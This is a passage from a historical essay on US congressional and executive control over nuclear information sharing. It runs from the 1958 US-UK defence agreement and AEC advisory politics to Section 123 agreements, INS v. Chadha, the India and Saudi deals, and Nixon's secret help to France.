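The two governments signed the agreement on July 3, the day after the new law was enacted. In his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom*, Eisenhower (1958) repeated his view that it was "wasteful in the extreme" for allies to solve problems their friends had already solved. Congress had cut the waiting period to 30 days for agreements submitted that year. It did not veto this one, which came into force in August.

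The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement allowed the two countries to exchange classified information for defence planning, training, delivery systems and military reactors. Under a separate clause, either country could share weapon designs only after consulting the other and determining that the recipient needed the information to improve its own weapons. Neither country therefore had an automatic right to the other's designs. The agreement also let Britain buy one complete submarine propulsion plant, which went into HMS Dreadnought, Britain's first nuclear submarine.

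The exchange started quickly. On August 19 the AEC and the Defense Department asked the president to approve its initial scope, according to a later *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*. At the second meeting, in Albuquerque in mid-September, the Americans handed over blueprints and material specifications for five warheads. The British gave similar information on several of their own, including a high-yield fission bomb already in their stockpile and a 2,200-pound thermonuclear bomb.

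Congress had required the president's personal determination for a new kind of sharing. Within three months, on September 30, Eisenhower delegated to the AEC and the Defense Department, acting jointly, most of the routine work of deciding what information to share. Today the Secretaries of Defense and Energy hold this power.

In May 1959 the governments extended the agreement. Britain could now buy components of atomic weapons other than warheads, and nuclear material could move in both directions, according to Hansard's *Atomic Energy Anglo-American Agreement*. The extension could not take effect until the full 60 days had passed.

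The agreement is still in force. The two governments signed the latest change, the *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), in Washington on July 25, 2024. President Biden sent it to Congress four days later under section 123(d), with his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement* (2024). The amendment took effect that November and made permanent the provisions on transferring material and equipment, which the governments had needed to renew every few years.

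### How Britain decided

British ministers had far more freedom. Clement Attlee's government decided to build an atomic bomb at a secret meeting in January 1947, from which the main economic ministers were excluded. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, persuaded the others by arguing that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

Parliament had little more say in 1958. Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy* records a Labour spokesman pointing out that Britain was agreeing to give secrets as well as receive them. He asked why the Commons should not discuss the agreement while Congress was considering it. Macmillan answered that the two countries had "a slightly different constitutional procedure" and would not promise a debate. MPs had to wait until that afternoon for the government to publish the text, which had been public in the United States since the day before.

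The British method was quick and kept secrets well. Macmillan was free to sign an agreement, but Britain could not get what it most wanted, American weapon designs, until Congress changed American law. The method also meant that the best public discussion of what Britain was getting took place in Congress rather than Parliament.

### Did Congress hold up a useful exchange?

Britain and the United States might both have saved some effort if they had started sharing in 1954. Britain spent years and a great deal of money working out things that American scientists already knew, at a time when defence spending was straining its economy. The exchange at Albuquerque suggests that the Americans had something to learn too.

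But Congress was only partly responsible for the delay. It took just over five months to grant the administration's request for authority to share designs. Strained relations between the two governments had also delayed sharing. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected in 1951, which added to American doubts about British security. In 1956 the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, and relations sank to their lowest point since the Second World War.

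Jack Edwards, a senior naval scientist who worked on the British reactor, later estimated that without the American plant Britain would have needed about two more years to get a submarine to sea, and he thought it would have been a worse one. He still regretted that the purchase had left Britain dependent on "the whim of the U.S. Congress". Jones attributes an earlier four-year delay in seriously investigating the right type of reactor to Britain's own decision to work on gas-cooled designs first.

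A stronger version of the complaint is that Eisenhower did not ask earlier because he expected to lose. This is probably at least partly true. Even after Sputnik, newspapers reported that the administration expected a stiff battle. If officials expect a committee to refuse, it can delay an exchange for years without ever voting, and a count of the days a bill spent in Congress will not include that delay.

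The other reading is that the conditions helped the bargain last by making it narrow. It was certainly narrow. Britain got one submarine propulsion plant, and the two navies did not cooperate on propulsion again until the mid-1990s. No other ally got weapon designs under the 1958 terms at the time.

The law protected weapon designs better than it kept the weapons themselves under American control. *Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts, 2025) describes how Eisenhower stretched the idea of American "custody" so that allied forces could hold American bombs. In 1959 a visiting congressman found a British officer in charge of a Thor missile holding both of the keys needed to launch it, though an American should have held one of them. An ally could come close to controlling a warhead whose blueprints American law would have denied to almost every other member of NATO.

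The 1958 agreement has lasted 68 years, while the Quebec Agreement lasted less than five and the informal arrangement of 1948 about two. This is partly because members of Congress had read the 1958 agreement, argued about it and had a chance to stop it, so nobody could later denounce it as a president's secret promise, as Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had denounced Roosevelt's. But Britain also had much more to offer in 1958 than in 1946, and the two countries had a common enemy with hydrogen bombs. Those two conditions would probably have kept some exchange going even under a looser law. The "substantial progress" test probably mattered most at the start, when it let senators who feared a general spread of weapons vote for an exchange with Britain.

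## How much did advisers and agency heads decide?

When Eisenhower determined in 1958 that Britain could safely receive warhead designs, he relied on other people's estimates of what the British already knew and how well they would protect what they received. Every president depends on advisers and officials in this way. Even those with no power to approve anything influence which options the president sees and how risky each one looks, so they can in effect reject an option by leaving it out.

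Physicists controlled nuclear information before the government took much interest in doing so. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on nuclear fission before journals published them. Sensitive papers went to a few researchers and would be published later under their original dates, so that their authors kept the credit. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes one paper that physicists had already withheld, which reported a measurement indicating that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and gave up on graphite in favor of heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it for their key experiments.

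### The Tolman committee

By the autumn of 1945, many scientists and contractors wanted to publish their wartime work. On November 2, General Groves appointed seven scientists to advise him on what to release. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. They reported in 15 days.

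The physicist John Manley, who later helped run the system, described the committee's reasoning in Physics Today in 1950. The committee doubted that concealing science could make the country safer in the long run. It saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would leave the country much weaker in perhaps twenty. It considered facts good candidates for release if they were already widely known or if a competent outsider could easily work them out. It sorted everything else by weighing its value to science and industry against its military value to a rival.

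| Class | Examples | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
| I: basic science with little direct bearing on making or using bombs | Medical research, fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory | At once |
| II: information useful to the country but with a direct bearing on bombs | Nuclear properties of critical isotopes, theory of the production plants | When international events allowed |
| III: military information of little use to science or peacetime industry | Weapon designs, stockpiles, production figures | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

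Under the committee's plan, a laboratory director would vouch for each document, a scientist would check it against a detailed guide, and a central office would decide whether to release it. Groves cleared the plan with Truman in March 1946, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a short history from the Energy Department's technical information office. Reviewers released about 500 documents by the end of the year. Some of their decisions required very fine distinctions, such as whether the project's figure for a nuclear constant, accurate to 2 percent, should stay secret if scientists had published one accurate to 10 percent before the war.

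Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act four months after the first guide came out. The Act did not list which data were safe to release, leaving the AEC to judge. The guide did list them, and Manley found no substantial change in policy or procedure over the next four years. In practice, seven scientists chosen by a general had decided much of what counted as Restricted Data. Few outsiders could dispute their decisions, because the guide was secret.

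The committee had less success when it argued for openness. In January 1946 it recommended releasing some whole fields of research, but the AEC did not officially recognise any unclassified fields until September 1948. Manley blamed a postwar "panicky attitude" towards anything connected with the atom.

The committee left Class III to the president and Congress, and nobody ever set up a clear procedure for it. Manley traced the route a government scientist's general article on the hydrogen bomb might take in 1950. Up to ten AEC offices and divisions could comment on it before it reached the commissioners, who might then consult three more committees and the State and Defense Departments before sending it to the president. Each reviewer, even without a formal veto, could raise an objection that somebody then had to answer.

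### Two committees with different rights

Congress attached two advisory committees to the AEC in 1946. The Military Liaison Committee, whose members represented the armed services, had the stronger legal position. The AEC had to consult it and keep it fully informed on all matters the committee considered military, so the AEC could not avoid consulting it by labeling a matter civilian. The committee could only make recommendations and appeal to the president. In *An Act To amend the Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1949), Congress added a chairman subject to Senate confirmation and required the committee's appeals to go through the Secretary of Defense.

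The General Advisory Committee (GAC) had nine civilian members, whom the president appointed for six-year terms without Senate confirmation. It advised on scientific and technical matters but had no right of appeal, and the 1946 Act did not require the AEC to keep it informed. Its influence came mostly from its members. Oppenheimer chaired it until 1952, and the first members also included Harvard's president, James Conant, and the Nobel laureates Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. Only one of the first five AEC commissioners, Robert Bacher, was a physicist.

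The GAC described its methods in Physics Today in 1952. It had met 30 times and reported by letter after each meeting, almost always unanimously. It had only a part-time secretary, because the members thought it wrong for part-time scientists to set themselves up as an autonomous agency. They relied on the AEC for facts and, increasingly, for their agenda. They thought this had perhaps made them take up some problems too late.

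Commissioners who were not scientists must have found a unanimous letter from the GAC hard to ignore. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), an official history of the AEC, describes how the GAC reported unfavourably in 1947 on a plan for an experimental power reactor at Oak Ridge. The commissioners did not reject the plan, but would not say when they might approve construction. Kenneth Pitzer, a former AEC research director, later complained that part-time advisers were sources of "high-level negative decision", *Time* reported. He thought some GAC members were among the worst offenders.

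### The wording of an approval

Officials could also decide a good deal by how they worded their requests to the commissioners. In the spring of 1948 James Fisk, then the AEC's research director, told Cyril Smith, a metallurgist on the GAC, that the metallurgy of plutonium was a possible topic for exchange with the British. Smith, who was about to travel to England, offered to discuss it at Harwell, Britain's atomic laboratory. Fisk asked the commissioners to approve an exchange on the "fundamental properties of reactor materials", in a paper that did not mention plutonium. They agreed on July 8, with Lewis Strauss dissenting. Fisk then authorised Smith to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium", a metal used mainly in bombs.

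Strauss saw Fisk's letter on August 12. He called Senator Hickenlooper, then chairman of the Joint Committee, and urged Sumner Pike, the AEC's acting chairman, to stop Smith. Smith was touring the Lake District with his family, but Pike reached him the next day, before he had gone to Harwell. Meanwhile, Hickenlooper and Vandenberg had complained at the Pentagon. Donald Carpenter, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, admitted that the authorisation was an error and arranged for his committee to hear of all future contacts.

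Fisk does not seem to have been hiding anything, since neither he nor Smith thought the phrase covered weapons. But the commissioners had voted on a category, and a member of their staff had decided what it included. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the incident left technical cooperation with Britain "almost in shambles". The law and the agreement with Britain had not changed, but officials had become much more cautious about using them.

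### The isotope dispute

Strauss had been in a similar dispute since 1947 over radioisotopes, unstable forms of chemical elements that give off detectable radiation. Doctors use them in treatment, and researchers use them to trace where a substance goes. The AEC made them in a reactor at Oak Ridge, which by mid-1947 had 96 unfilled requests from abroad, 73 of them for medical research and therapy (Creager 2009, *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*).

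The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee strongly favoured exporting isotopes. None of those on the proposed list could directly help anyone build an atomic weapon. Commission staff also thought the programme could provide intelligence, because foreign recipients would have to report on their work and let visiting scientists into their laboratories. If a well-known physicist did not apply, that might suggest he was working on something more dangerous.

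On August 19, 1947, the AEC commissioners voted four to one in favor of exporting isotopes. Strauss, who dissented, argued that isotopes would help foreign research in metallurgy and plutonium chemistry, and he doubted that the AEC could control where they went after delivery. His colleagues thought that refusing would harm America's reputation more than exports could harm its security. Canada's new reactor was already running, so foreign scientists would soon have another supplier. The majority sent Strauss's arguments to the State Department along with their own. The department approved the exports, and Truman announced that they would be "principally for medical and biological research".

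Strauss then asked for a monthly list of every shipment, with its destination and purpose. The AEC had made 356 shipments by the end of 1948, about 90 percent of them for medicine or physiology. In April 1949 it sent one millicurie of radioactive iron to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, for research on heat-resistant steel that might be useful in jet engines. Strauss complained to his fellow commissioners in May that he thought this shipment broke the Atomic Energy Act. Hickenlooper made the same charge at a Joint Committee hearing on June 8, as part of a wider attack on the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, for "incredible mismanagement". Creager found several signs that Strauss had been passing information to Hickenlooper, including a copy of a Strauss memorandum in the senator's papers.

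Strauss's legal case against the exports was weak, because the Act barred exchanges of information on industrial uses and the AEC had sent Norway a material rather than information. Strauss blurred the difference by testifying about the spread of "knowledge". According to the Chapter Eleven endnotes of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the bomb's physicists, the AEC lawyer Joseph Volpe had earlier told Strauss that nothing in the Act made the exports illegal, and Strauss had stopped speaking to him. Strauss had a stronger argument that steel research for a defence laboratory was very different from the medical programme Truman had described.

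Oppenheimer testified on June 13. When members asked whether the isotopes might help the Soviet Union build a bomb, he suggested they were no more useful for that than a shovel. Time's *The Brothers* reported that he "stole the show". He also humiliated Strauss, who remembered it.

The Joint Committee's majority cleared the AEC in an 87-page report, while Hickenlooper's minority report was three pages long. The majority noted that the State Department, the Defense Department and the Military Liaison Committee had not objected to the exports, and it treated Strauss's dissent as a healthy sign. But the hearings exhausted Lilienthal, who left office within a year, and Hewlett and Duncan describe the AEC afterwards as "confused and cautious".

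The AEC kept exporting isotopes, and in 1951 it extended the programme to industrial uses. By then, buyers were turning to Britain and Canada, which had looser rules. Within a year of starting its own exports, Britain was shipping more isotopes abroad than Oak Ridge. The majority's estimate of the risk looks better than Strauss's, because a tiny sample of iron for a NATO ally was a poor reason to stop a programme that other countries could easily replace.

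### Strauss's two posts and Oppenheimer's clearance

Eisenhower made Strauss his special adviser on atomic energy in March 1953 and chairman of the AEC that July, and Strauss kept both posts. As chairman he had one vote out of five, but as an adviser he could see the president alone, and his fellow commissioners had no way to check what he said. In 1947 he had needed his colleagues' agreement to present his dissent to the State Department, but now he could take his view straight to the president even when most of the commissioners disagreed.

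Oppenheimer had left the GAC when his term ended in 1952, but he was still an AEC consultant with access to secrets. He and Strauss had also disagreed about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the GAC had advised against an all-out effort to build one. Strauss wanted the effort, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former staff director of the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information while they investigated the charge. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The government's lawyer pressed Oppenheimer on his hydrogen bomb advice. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that Oppenheimer conceded he had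 signed a statement opposing the weapon itself as well as a crash programme to build it.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. On June 29, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the AEC agreed by four votes to one. Commissioner Henry Smyth, who had written the government's 1945 account of the bomb project, dissented.

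As Rabi told the board, the government could simply have stopped asking for Oppenheimer's advice if it no longer wanted it. Revoking his clearance also prevented other agencies and laboratories from consulting him on secret work, and he could no longer read the documents he would have needed to dispute an official estimate. Congress had given GAC members fixed terms, but these are of little use when the executive can cut off an adviser's access to secret papers by revoking his clearance.

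Oppenheimer would probably have kept his clearance in 1954 if he had supported the hydrogen bomb and been kinder to Strauss. The board's majority said that his conduct over the bomb was disturbing. The AEC's majority set that aside and relied on his character and associations, including lies he had told security officers during the war. A security agency could reasonably care about those lies, but the AEC had known most of the story in 1947, when it cleared him with Strauss's agreement.

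### Rickover's informal veto

Hyman Rickover was far more successful at keeping his position. In the summer of 1947 he was a Navy captain touring the AEC's laboratories with a few other officers, and it was unclear whether anything would come of their interest in nuclear propulsion. An AEC official was impressed by his industry, "if not by his diplomacy", as Hewlett and Duncan put it, and urged the Navy to keep the group working. From 1949 Rickover ran the naval reactor programme for both the Navy and the AEC, so he could approve his own Navy requests as an AEC official.

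This gave him great influence over what the United States shared. Other people had to approve any transfer of submarine reactor information, but they depended on him to say what the transfer would reveal and whether his engineers had time to explain the information, and few of them knew enough to contradict him. After the British mission of 1957, he preferred to sell Britain one complete propulsion plant, which would take less of his staff's time than a long exchange between designers. He cannot have caused all of the navies' long break in cooperation afterwards, since he retired in 1982.

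The Navy had tried to get rid of Rickover much earlier. It twice passed him over for promotion, which would have forced him to retire in 1953, but members of Congress intervened and the Navy gave way. Oppenheimer had no comparable protection. He gave advice, which a president could get from somebody else, while Rickover ran a programme that Congress badly wanted to succeed. Rickover's expertise gave him an effective veto partly because his allies in Congress made him hard to replace.

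### How the safeguards fared

Voting by five commissioners worked fairly well when they knew exactly what they were voting on. The isotope exports, for example, went ahead despite a determined opponent, and both sides put their reasons on paper. But commissioners sometimes voted on wording that left the real choice to the staff who would interpret it later. Voting also could not control a chairman's private talks with the president. Congress tried to limit Strauss by writing into the 1954 Act that every commissioner, including the chairman, had equal authority and one vote. In 1955 it added that each must have full access to the information needed for the job.

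Recorded dissents seldom changed a decision. Lilienthal worried that the AEC could not work as a team if one member kept trying to reverse its votes, and Strauss's campaign gave him good reason to worry. But a dissent can help people who reopen the question later. Smyth's dissent from the AEC's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer had no practical effect at the time. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

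The Military Liaison Committee's right to be informed was probably more useful than its right of appeal. In 1948 Carpenter got the procedure he wanted without taking anything to the president. The GAC had to rely on its reputation, which mattered less once the president had rejected its most important advice. Congress repealed the GAC's legal basis in 1977 and the Military Liaison Committee's in 1986, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

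Direct reporting to Congress let dissenters take their objections outside their agency, but what Congress learned depended heavily on who was reporting. While he was a commissioner in the minority, Strauss gave Hickenlooper material against his own agency, but as the agency's chairman he withheld his advice to the president from Hickenlooper's committee.

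## How has nuclear technology been shared when Congress objected or was not told?

By 1958 Congress could veto military nuclear agreements, and the Joint Committee had a right to see civil ones in advance. Presidents have still shared nuclear technology over the objections of many members of Congress, at times telling at most a handful of them. They could sign an open agreement with the other government, let an agency authorise an American company to share the technology, or have officials give unrecorded advice. Congress usually had less control over these methods than the law appeared to give it.

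### The steps of a Section 123 agreement

Until 1974 Congress had no veto over civil agreements. In May of that year India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. A month later President Richard Nixon offered power reactors to Egypt and Israel. In October Congress extended its veto to agreements covering reactors of more than five thermal megawatts, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations*. Every commercial power reactor is far above that limit.

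The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further by dictating much of what a new agreement must contain. The other country has to accept nine conditions:

- Safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, will continue on everything transferred, even if the agreement ends.
- A country without nuclear weapons will let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, safeguard all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that owe nothing to the United States.
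- The country will not use anything transferred for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
- The United States may demand its material and equipment back if the country explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.
- The country will not pass anything on without American consent.
- It will keep the material physically secure.
- It will not enrich or reprocess the material without American consent. (Both processes can yield material for bombs.)
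- It will store plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places the United States has approved.
- The same conditions will apply to whatever it builds or makes with sensitive American technology.

The president can exempt an agreement from any of these criteria by finding that applying that criterion would seriously harm American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons or otherwise endanger the common defence and security.

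The State Department negotiates the agreement, with the Energy Department's technical help and concurrence. The Secretary of State then writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, with a classified annex, on whether the text meets each criterion. To approve the agreement, the president must make a written determination about security, as the law has required since 1954. He sends the text to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee and consults them for at least 30 days. The agreement then remains before Congress for another 60 days, during which both committees must hold hearings and make a recommendation.

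If Congress does nothing for 90 days, the agreement can take effect. Only days of "continuous session" count, which excludes long adjournments, so the wait can easily last four months.

### What the Supreme Court did to the veto

Congress lost the veto it had relied on since 1958 in a case about a student visa. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but in 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled the suspension by its own resolution. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the House could not do this. The Court reasoned that an act changing people's legal rights is legislation, which under the Constitution must pass both houses and then go to the president.

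Both houses could veto a nuclear agreement without presenting their resolution to the president, so the veto met only half of this test. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court affirmed a ruling against another two-house veto, which left little doubt that the nuclear veto was also unconstitutional. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that Congress would now have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing over power without any check.

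In July 1985 Congress switched to a joint resolution of disapproval, which must go to the president for signature. A president who has just approved an agreement will almost certainly veto a resolution against it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override the veto.

If everyone votes, two-thirds is 290 of 435 members in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate. The president therefore prevails with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators. An agreement would still go ahead even if all 435 representatives and 66 senators voted against it.

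Congress also increased its own power in 1985. If the president exempts an agreement from any of the nine criteria, it now takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This is constitutional because such a resolution is an ordinary law. The table gives the votes needed under each rule, assuming everyone votes and the vice president sides with the president in a tied Senate.

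| Rule | Votes that stop the agreement | Votes that save it |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent resolution, before 1983 | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
| Joint resolution of disapproval, after a presidential veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
| Joint resolution of approval, for an exempted agreement | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators |

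Presidents often have more votes than they need to sustain a veto. In 2019 both chambers passed resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed them. A Senate vote to override then failed, with 45 in favor and 40 against, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Senate fails in bid to block Trump from selling arms to Saudis*. An override needed 57 of the 85 votes cast, so 29 votes against would have been enough to sustain the veto.

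Congress has never enacted a joint resolution of disapproval against a Section 123 agreement. Agreements can still fail for political reasons during congressional review. President George W. Bush sent Congress an agreement with Russia in May 2008 and withdrew it in September, after Russia's war with Georgia. President Barack Obama resubmitted it in 2010, and it took effect in January 2011.

### China and India

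The Reagan administration submitted a nuclear cooperation agreement with China to Congress in July 1985. China already had nuclear weapons, so it did not have to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. Critics had stronger grounds to object to the agreement's vague wording on safeguards and on American consent to reprocessing. They also suspected China of helping Pakistan build a bomb.

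The administration maintained that the agreement met every applicable criterion, so it could have taken effect without a vote. Congress instead passed a resolution approving it with conditions, which Reagan signed in December. No American company could export nuclear material, equipment or technology under the agreement until the president had certified three things and Congress had been in session for 30 more days. He had to certify that arrangements with China would be effective in ensuring peaceful use, that China had supplied further information about its policies and was not helping other countries towards a bomb in ways that American law penalises, and that the wording on reprocessing did not oblige the United States to approve it.

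Neither Reagan nor his successor, George H. W. Bush, made the certification. Congress added more conditions after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. President Bill Clinton finally certified China in January 1998, and cooperation could begin that March, more than twelve years after the agreement was signed. Congress had imposed this delay through an ordinary law, which Reagan accepted because it also gave him the agreement he wanted.

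Legally, India was a harder case. It had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, and kept some of its reactors closed to inspectors. It could not meet the legal requirement for safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities, so the agreement needed an exemption, which required Congress to vote in favour.

In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president waive the criterion for India once it had separated its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and taken several other steps. The finished agreement reached Congress in September 2008. The House approved it 298 to 117 on September 27, and the Senate approved it 86 to 13 on October 1. President Bush signed the approval into law a week later. That law also requires the president to keep the two foreign affairs committees fully and currently informed of negotiations on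 any new civil nuclear agreement.

The China agreement, which supposedly met the criteria, took twelve years to begin operating, while Congress approved the India agreement, which openly failed them, within a month of receiving it. The formal approval requirement seems a poor guide to how much trouble an agreement will have. Most members wanted closer relations with India, and many distrusted China. The required vote still mattered for India, because it made the Bush administration explain the bargain in public for more than three years and accept conditions before it had a final text.

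### Part 810 and the Saudi authorisations

American companies can share some nuclear knowledge with a country that has no Section 123 agreement. Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Secretary of Energy authorise Americans to help produce special nuclear material abroad if the help will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The rules, in Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, cover unclassified technology and assistance, such as reactor designs, training and engineering advice. Shipping a reactor or its fuel requires a separate licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and normally a Section 123 agreement.

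A general authorisation covers most ordinary civil nuclear work for many countries. For others, including Saudi Arabia, a company must apply to the Energy Department for a specific authorisation. The State Department must agree, so it can block the application. The Energy Department must also consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but none of these three can veto it. Congress does not vote on the authorisation, and there is no waiting period for Congress to review it.

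Between December 2017 and February 2019, the Energy Department approved seven specific authorisations that let companies do preliminary work on nuclear power for Saudi Arabia before the US and Saudi governments had a Section 123 agreement. The department had normally made such authorisations available in a public reading room. It said it withheld these because each company had asked it to in writing.

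News reports revealed six of them in March 2019. Members of both parties complained that they had not known, and the Energy Secretary, Rick Perry, defended the secrecy, saying it protected the companies' commercial information. In June Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia disclosed the full number and some of the dates. The department had approved one on October 18, 2018, sixteen days after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, a Virginia resident, and another on February 18, 2019.

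There was a reasonable case for keeping a company's technical proposals from its competitors. But a rival would probably gain little from learning that an approval existed, and commercial confidentiality seems a weak reason to keep the approvals from congressional committees, which handle far more sensitive material. Lobbying by private parties close to Trump also made the secrecy look worse. A House Oversight Committee report that July, described by The Times of Israel, criticised their influence and alleged that Trump's friend Tom Barrack had promoted companies hoping to sell nuclear technology to Saudi Arabia while seeking a government post.

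Senators Robert Menendez, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, asked Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate the wider negotiations. In 2020 the auditors reported that they could not establish whether the executive branch had kept the committees fully informed, as the law had required since 2008, and suggested that Congress require regular briefings.

In December 2019 Congress also tightened the rules for future agreements. It barred the president from submitting the assessment statement for a new partner that had not adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1997 arrangement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. To waive the prohibition, the president only has to send four committees a report on how the agreement would serve American interests. The prohibition then lifts automatically after 90 days.

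### Where the Saudi and South Korean agreements stand

Trump used the waiver in his second term. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia declared their negotiations complete, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the required report went to Congress at about the same time. According to Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, the report described a bilateral safeguards agreement that would replace the Additional Protocol. The two energy ministers signed the cooperation and safeguards agreements on July 22, 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) called the result a "multi-billion-dollar partnership".

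The agreement would last 30 years. It leaves open the possibility that the United States will later approve uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, whose leaders have said they would seek nuclear weapons if Iran got them. The administration says the text contains every term the Atomic Energy Act requires. This may well be right, because the 1978 criteria do not forbid enrichment and predate the Additional Protocol by two decades. If so, the agreement needs no exemption and no vote in favour.

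Congress received the text of the Saudi nuclear deal on August 24, with two classified side letters. According to JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal*, eighteen senators, two of them Republicans, asked the administration to publish the letters and wrote that they knew of "no precedent" for withholding such documents. The administration refused. Senator Jeff Merkley, who leads the opposition, has read the letters. "There's no reason they should be secret," he said, but he cannot explain why without revealing what they say, so he cannot use them to persuade voters or most of the press.

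Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a joint resolution of disapproval against the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement in October, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from Merkley's office. In early December, aides from both parties expected a close vote in the Senate, where a simple majority would pass the resolution. Berliner Zeitung's *Angst vor atomarem Wettrüsten* reported that Merkley could bring it up on December 8 at the earliest. The agreement can take effect after December 14.

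The administration may not need 34 senators to sustain a veto. The House is not expected to vote before the deadline because of its procedural timetable, according to Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he’ll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). A resolution that passes only one chamber never reaches the president, so he would not need to veto it. His advantage is therefore greater than the votes needed for an override suggest, since leaders who support an agreement in one chamber can save it without any member voting for it. The next Congress could still pass a law to restrict the cooperation, but Trump could veto that too.

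Trump himself created the most effective current obstacle to the agreement. He has insisted that it will not be final until Saudi Arabia establishes relations with Israel, as WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* notes, and Saudi Arabia says it will do this only if Israel agrees to a clear path to a Palestinian state. Merkley also says that the two governments have yet to exchange some of the documents needed to bring the agreement into force. But Trump could drop his condition, and Congress could not then review the agreement again under section 123.

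South Korea already has a civil nuclear agreement with the United States. When the previous one was about to expire in 2014, Congress passed a special law allowing a two-year extension and in return required a report on the negotiations every 180 days. The new agreement took effect in 2015, runs for 20 years, and leaves enrichment to later decisions between the two governments. In November 2025 the Trump administration announced that it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea and approved of the country building nuclear-powered attack submarines.

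The submarines raise a separate legal problem, because the 2015 agreement forbids military use. To provide reactor data or fuel for them, the United States would need a military agreement like those Britain got in 1958 and Australia got more recently. Even with the announcement and the president's approval, that agreement must also wait before Congress, where a president could again save it from rejection with the support of a third of one chamber.

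### Comments on French designs

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, without American designs. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy submitted an agreement to give France classified information for planning, training and operating delivery systems. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered it in open session and noted that it resembled earlier agreements with West Germany, Italy and other NATO allies. None of them allowed weapon designs to be shared. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's White House formally ruled out helping France's strategic forces. The two governments suspended the 1961 agreement when France left NATO's military command in 1966.

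Nixon secretly reversed this policy. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought a stronger French force would help against the Soviet Union. In December 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. Nixon decided "to be forthcoming" after meeting President Georges Pompidou in February 1970. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Gerard Smith, begged Kissinger not to agree to the request, partly because of how West Germany might react. In March 1971 Nixon approved what his staff called "minimal aid". American experts could help France make its existing missiles more reliable but not develop new ones, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*.

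Congress knew about part of this. Nixon had also approved talks on preventing nuclear accidents, but officials would not start them without the Joint Committee, so they spent months winning over its chairman, John Pastore. At a hearing in November 1971, members asked who had proposed the talks, what information officials could share, and how the Soviet Union might respond. *Memorandum from Theodore L Eliot Jr. to Henry A. Kissinger* (Eliot, 1971) reports that most members favoured the talks, with Stuart Symington the exception. The talks began the next June, under instructions not to reveal Restricted Data on weapon design.

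By 1973 the French wanted help with the warheads themselves. Robert Galley, the defence minister, flew secretly to California that summer to see Kissinger. Their cover story was that Galley's plane had been diverted and he had dropped in on an old acquaintance. Kissinger told him that when Americans could not hand over information, they could still "critique what you are doing" and say when an approach was wrong. He compared this to a seminar, and said it was necessary because "we have to be in a domestic situation we can defend".

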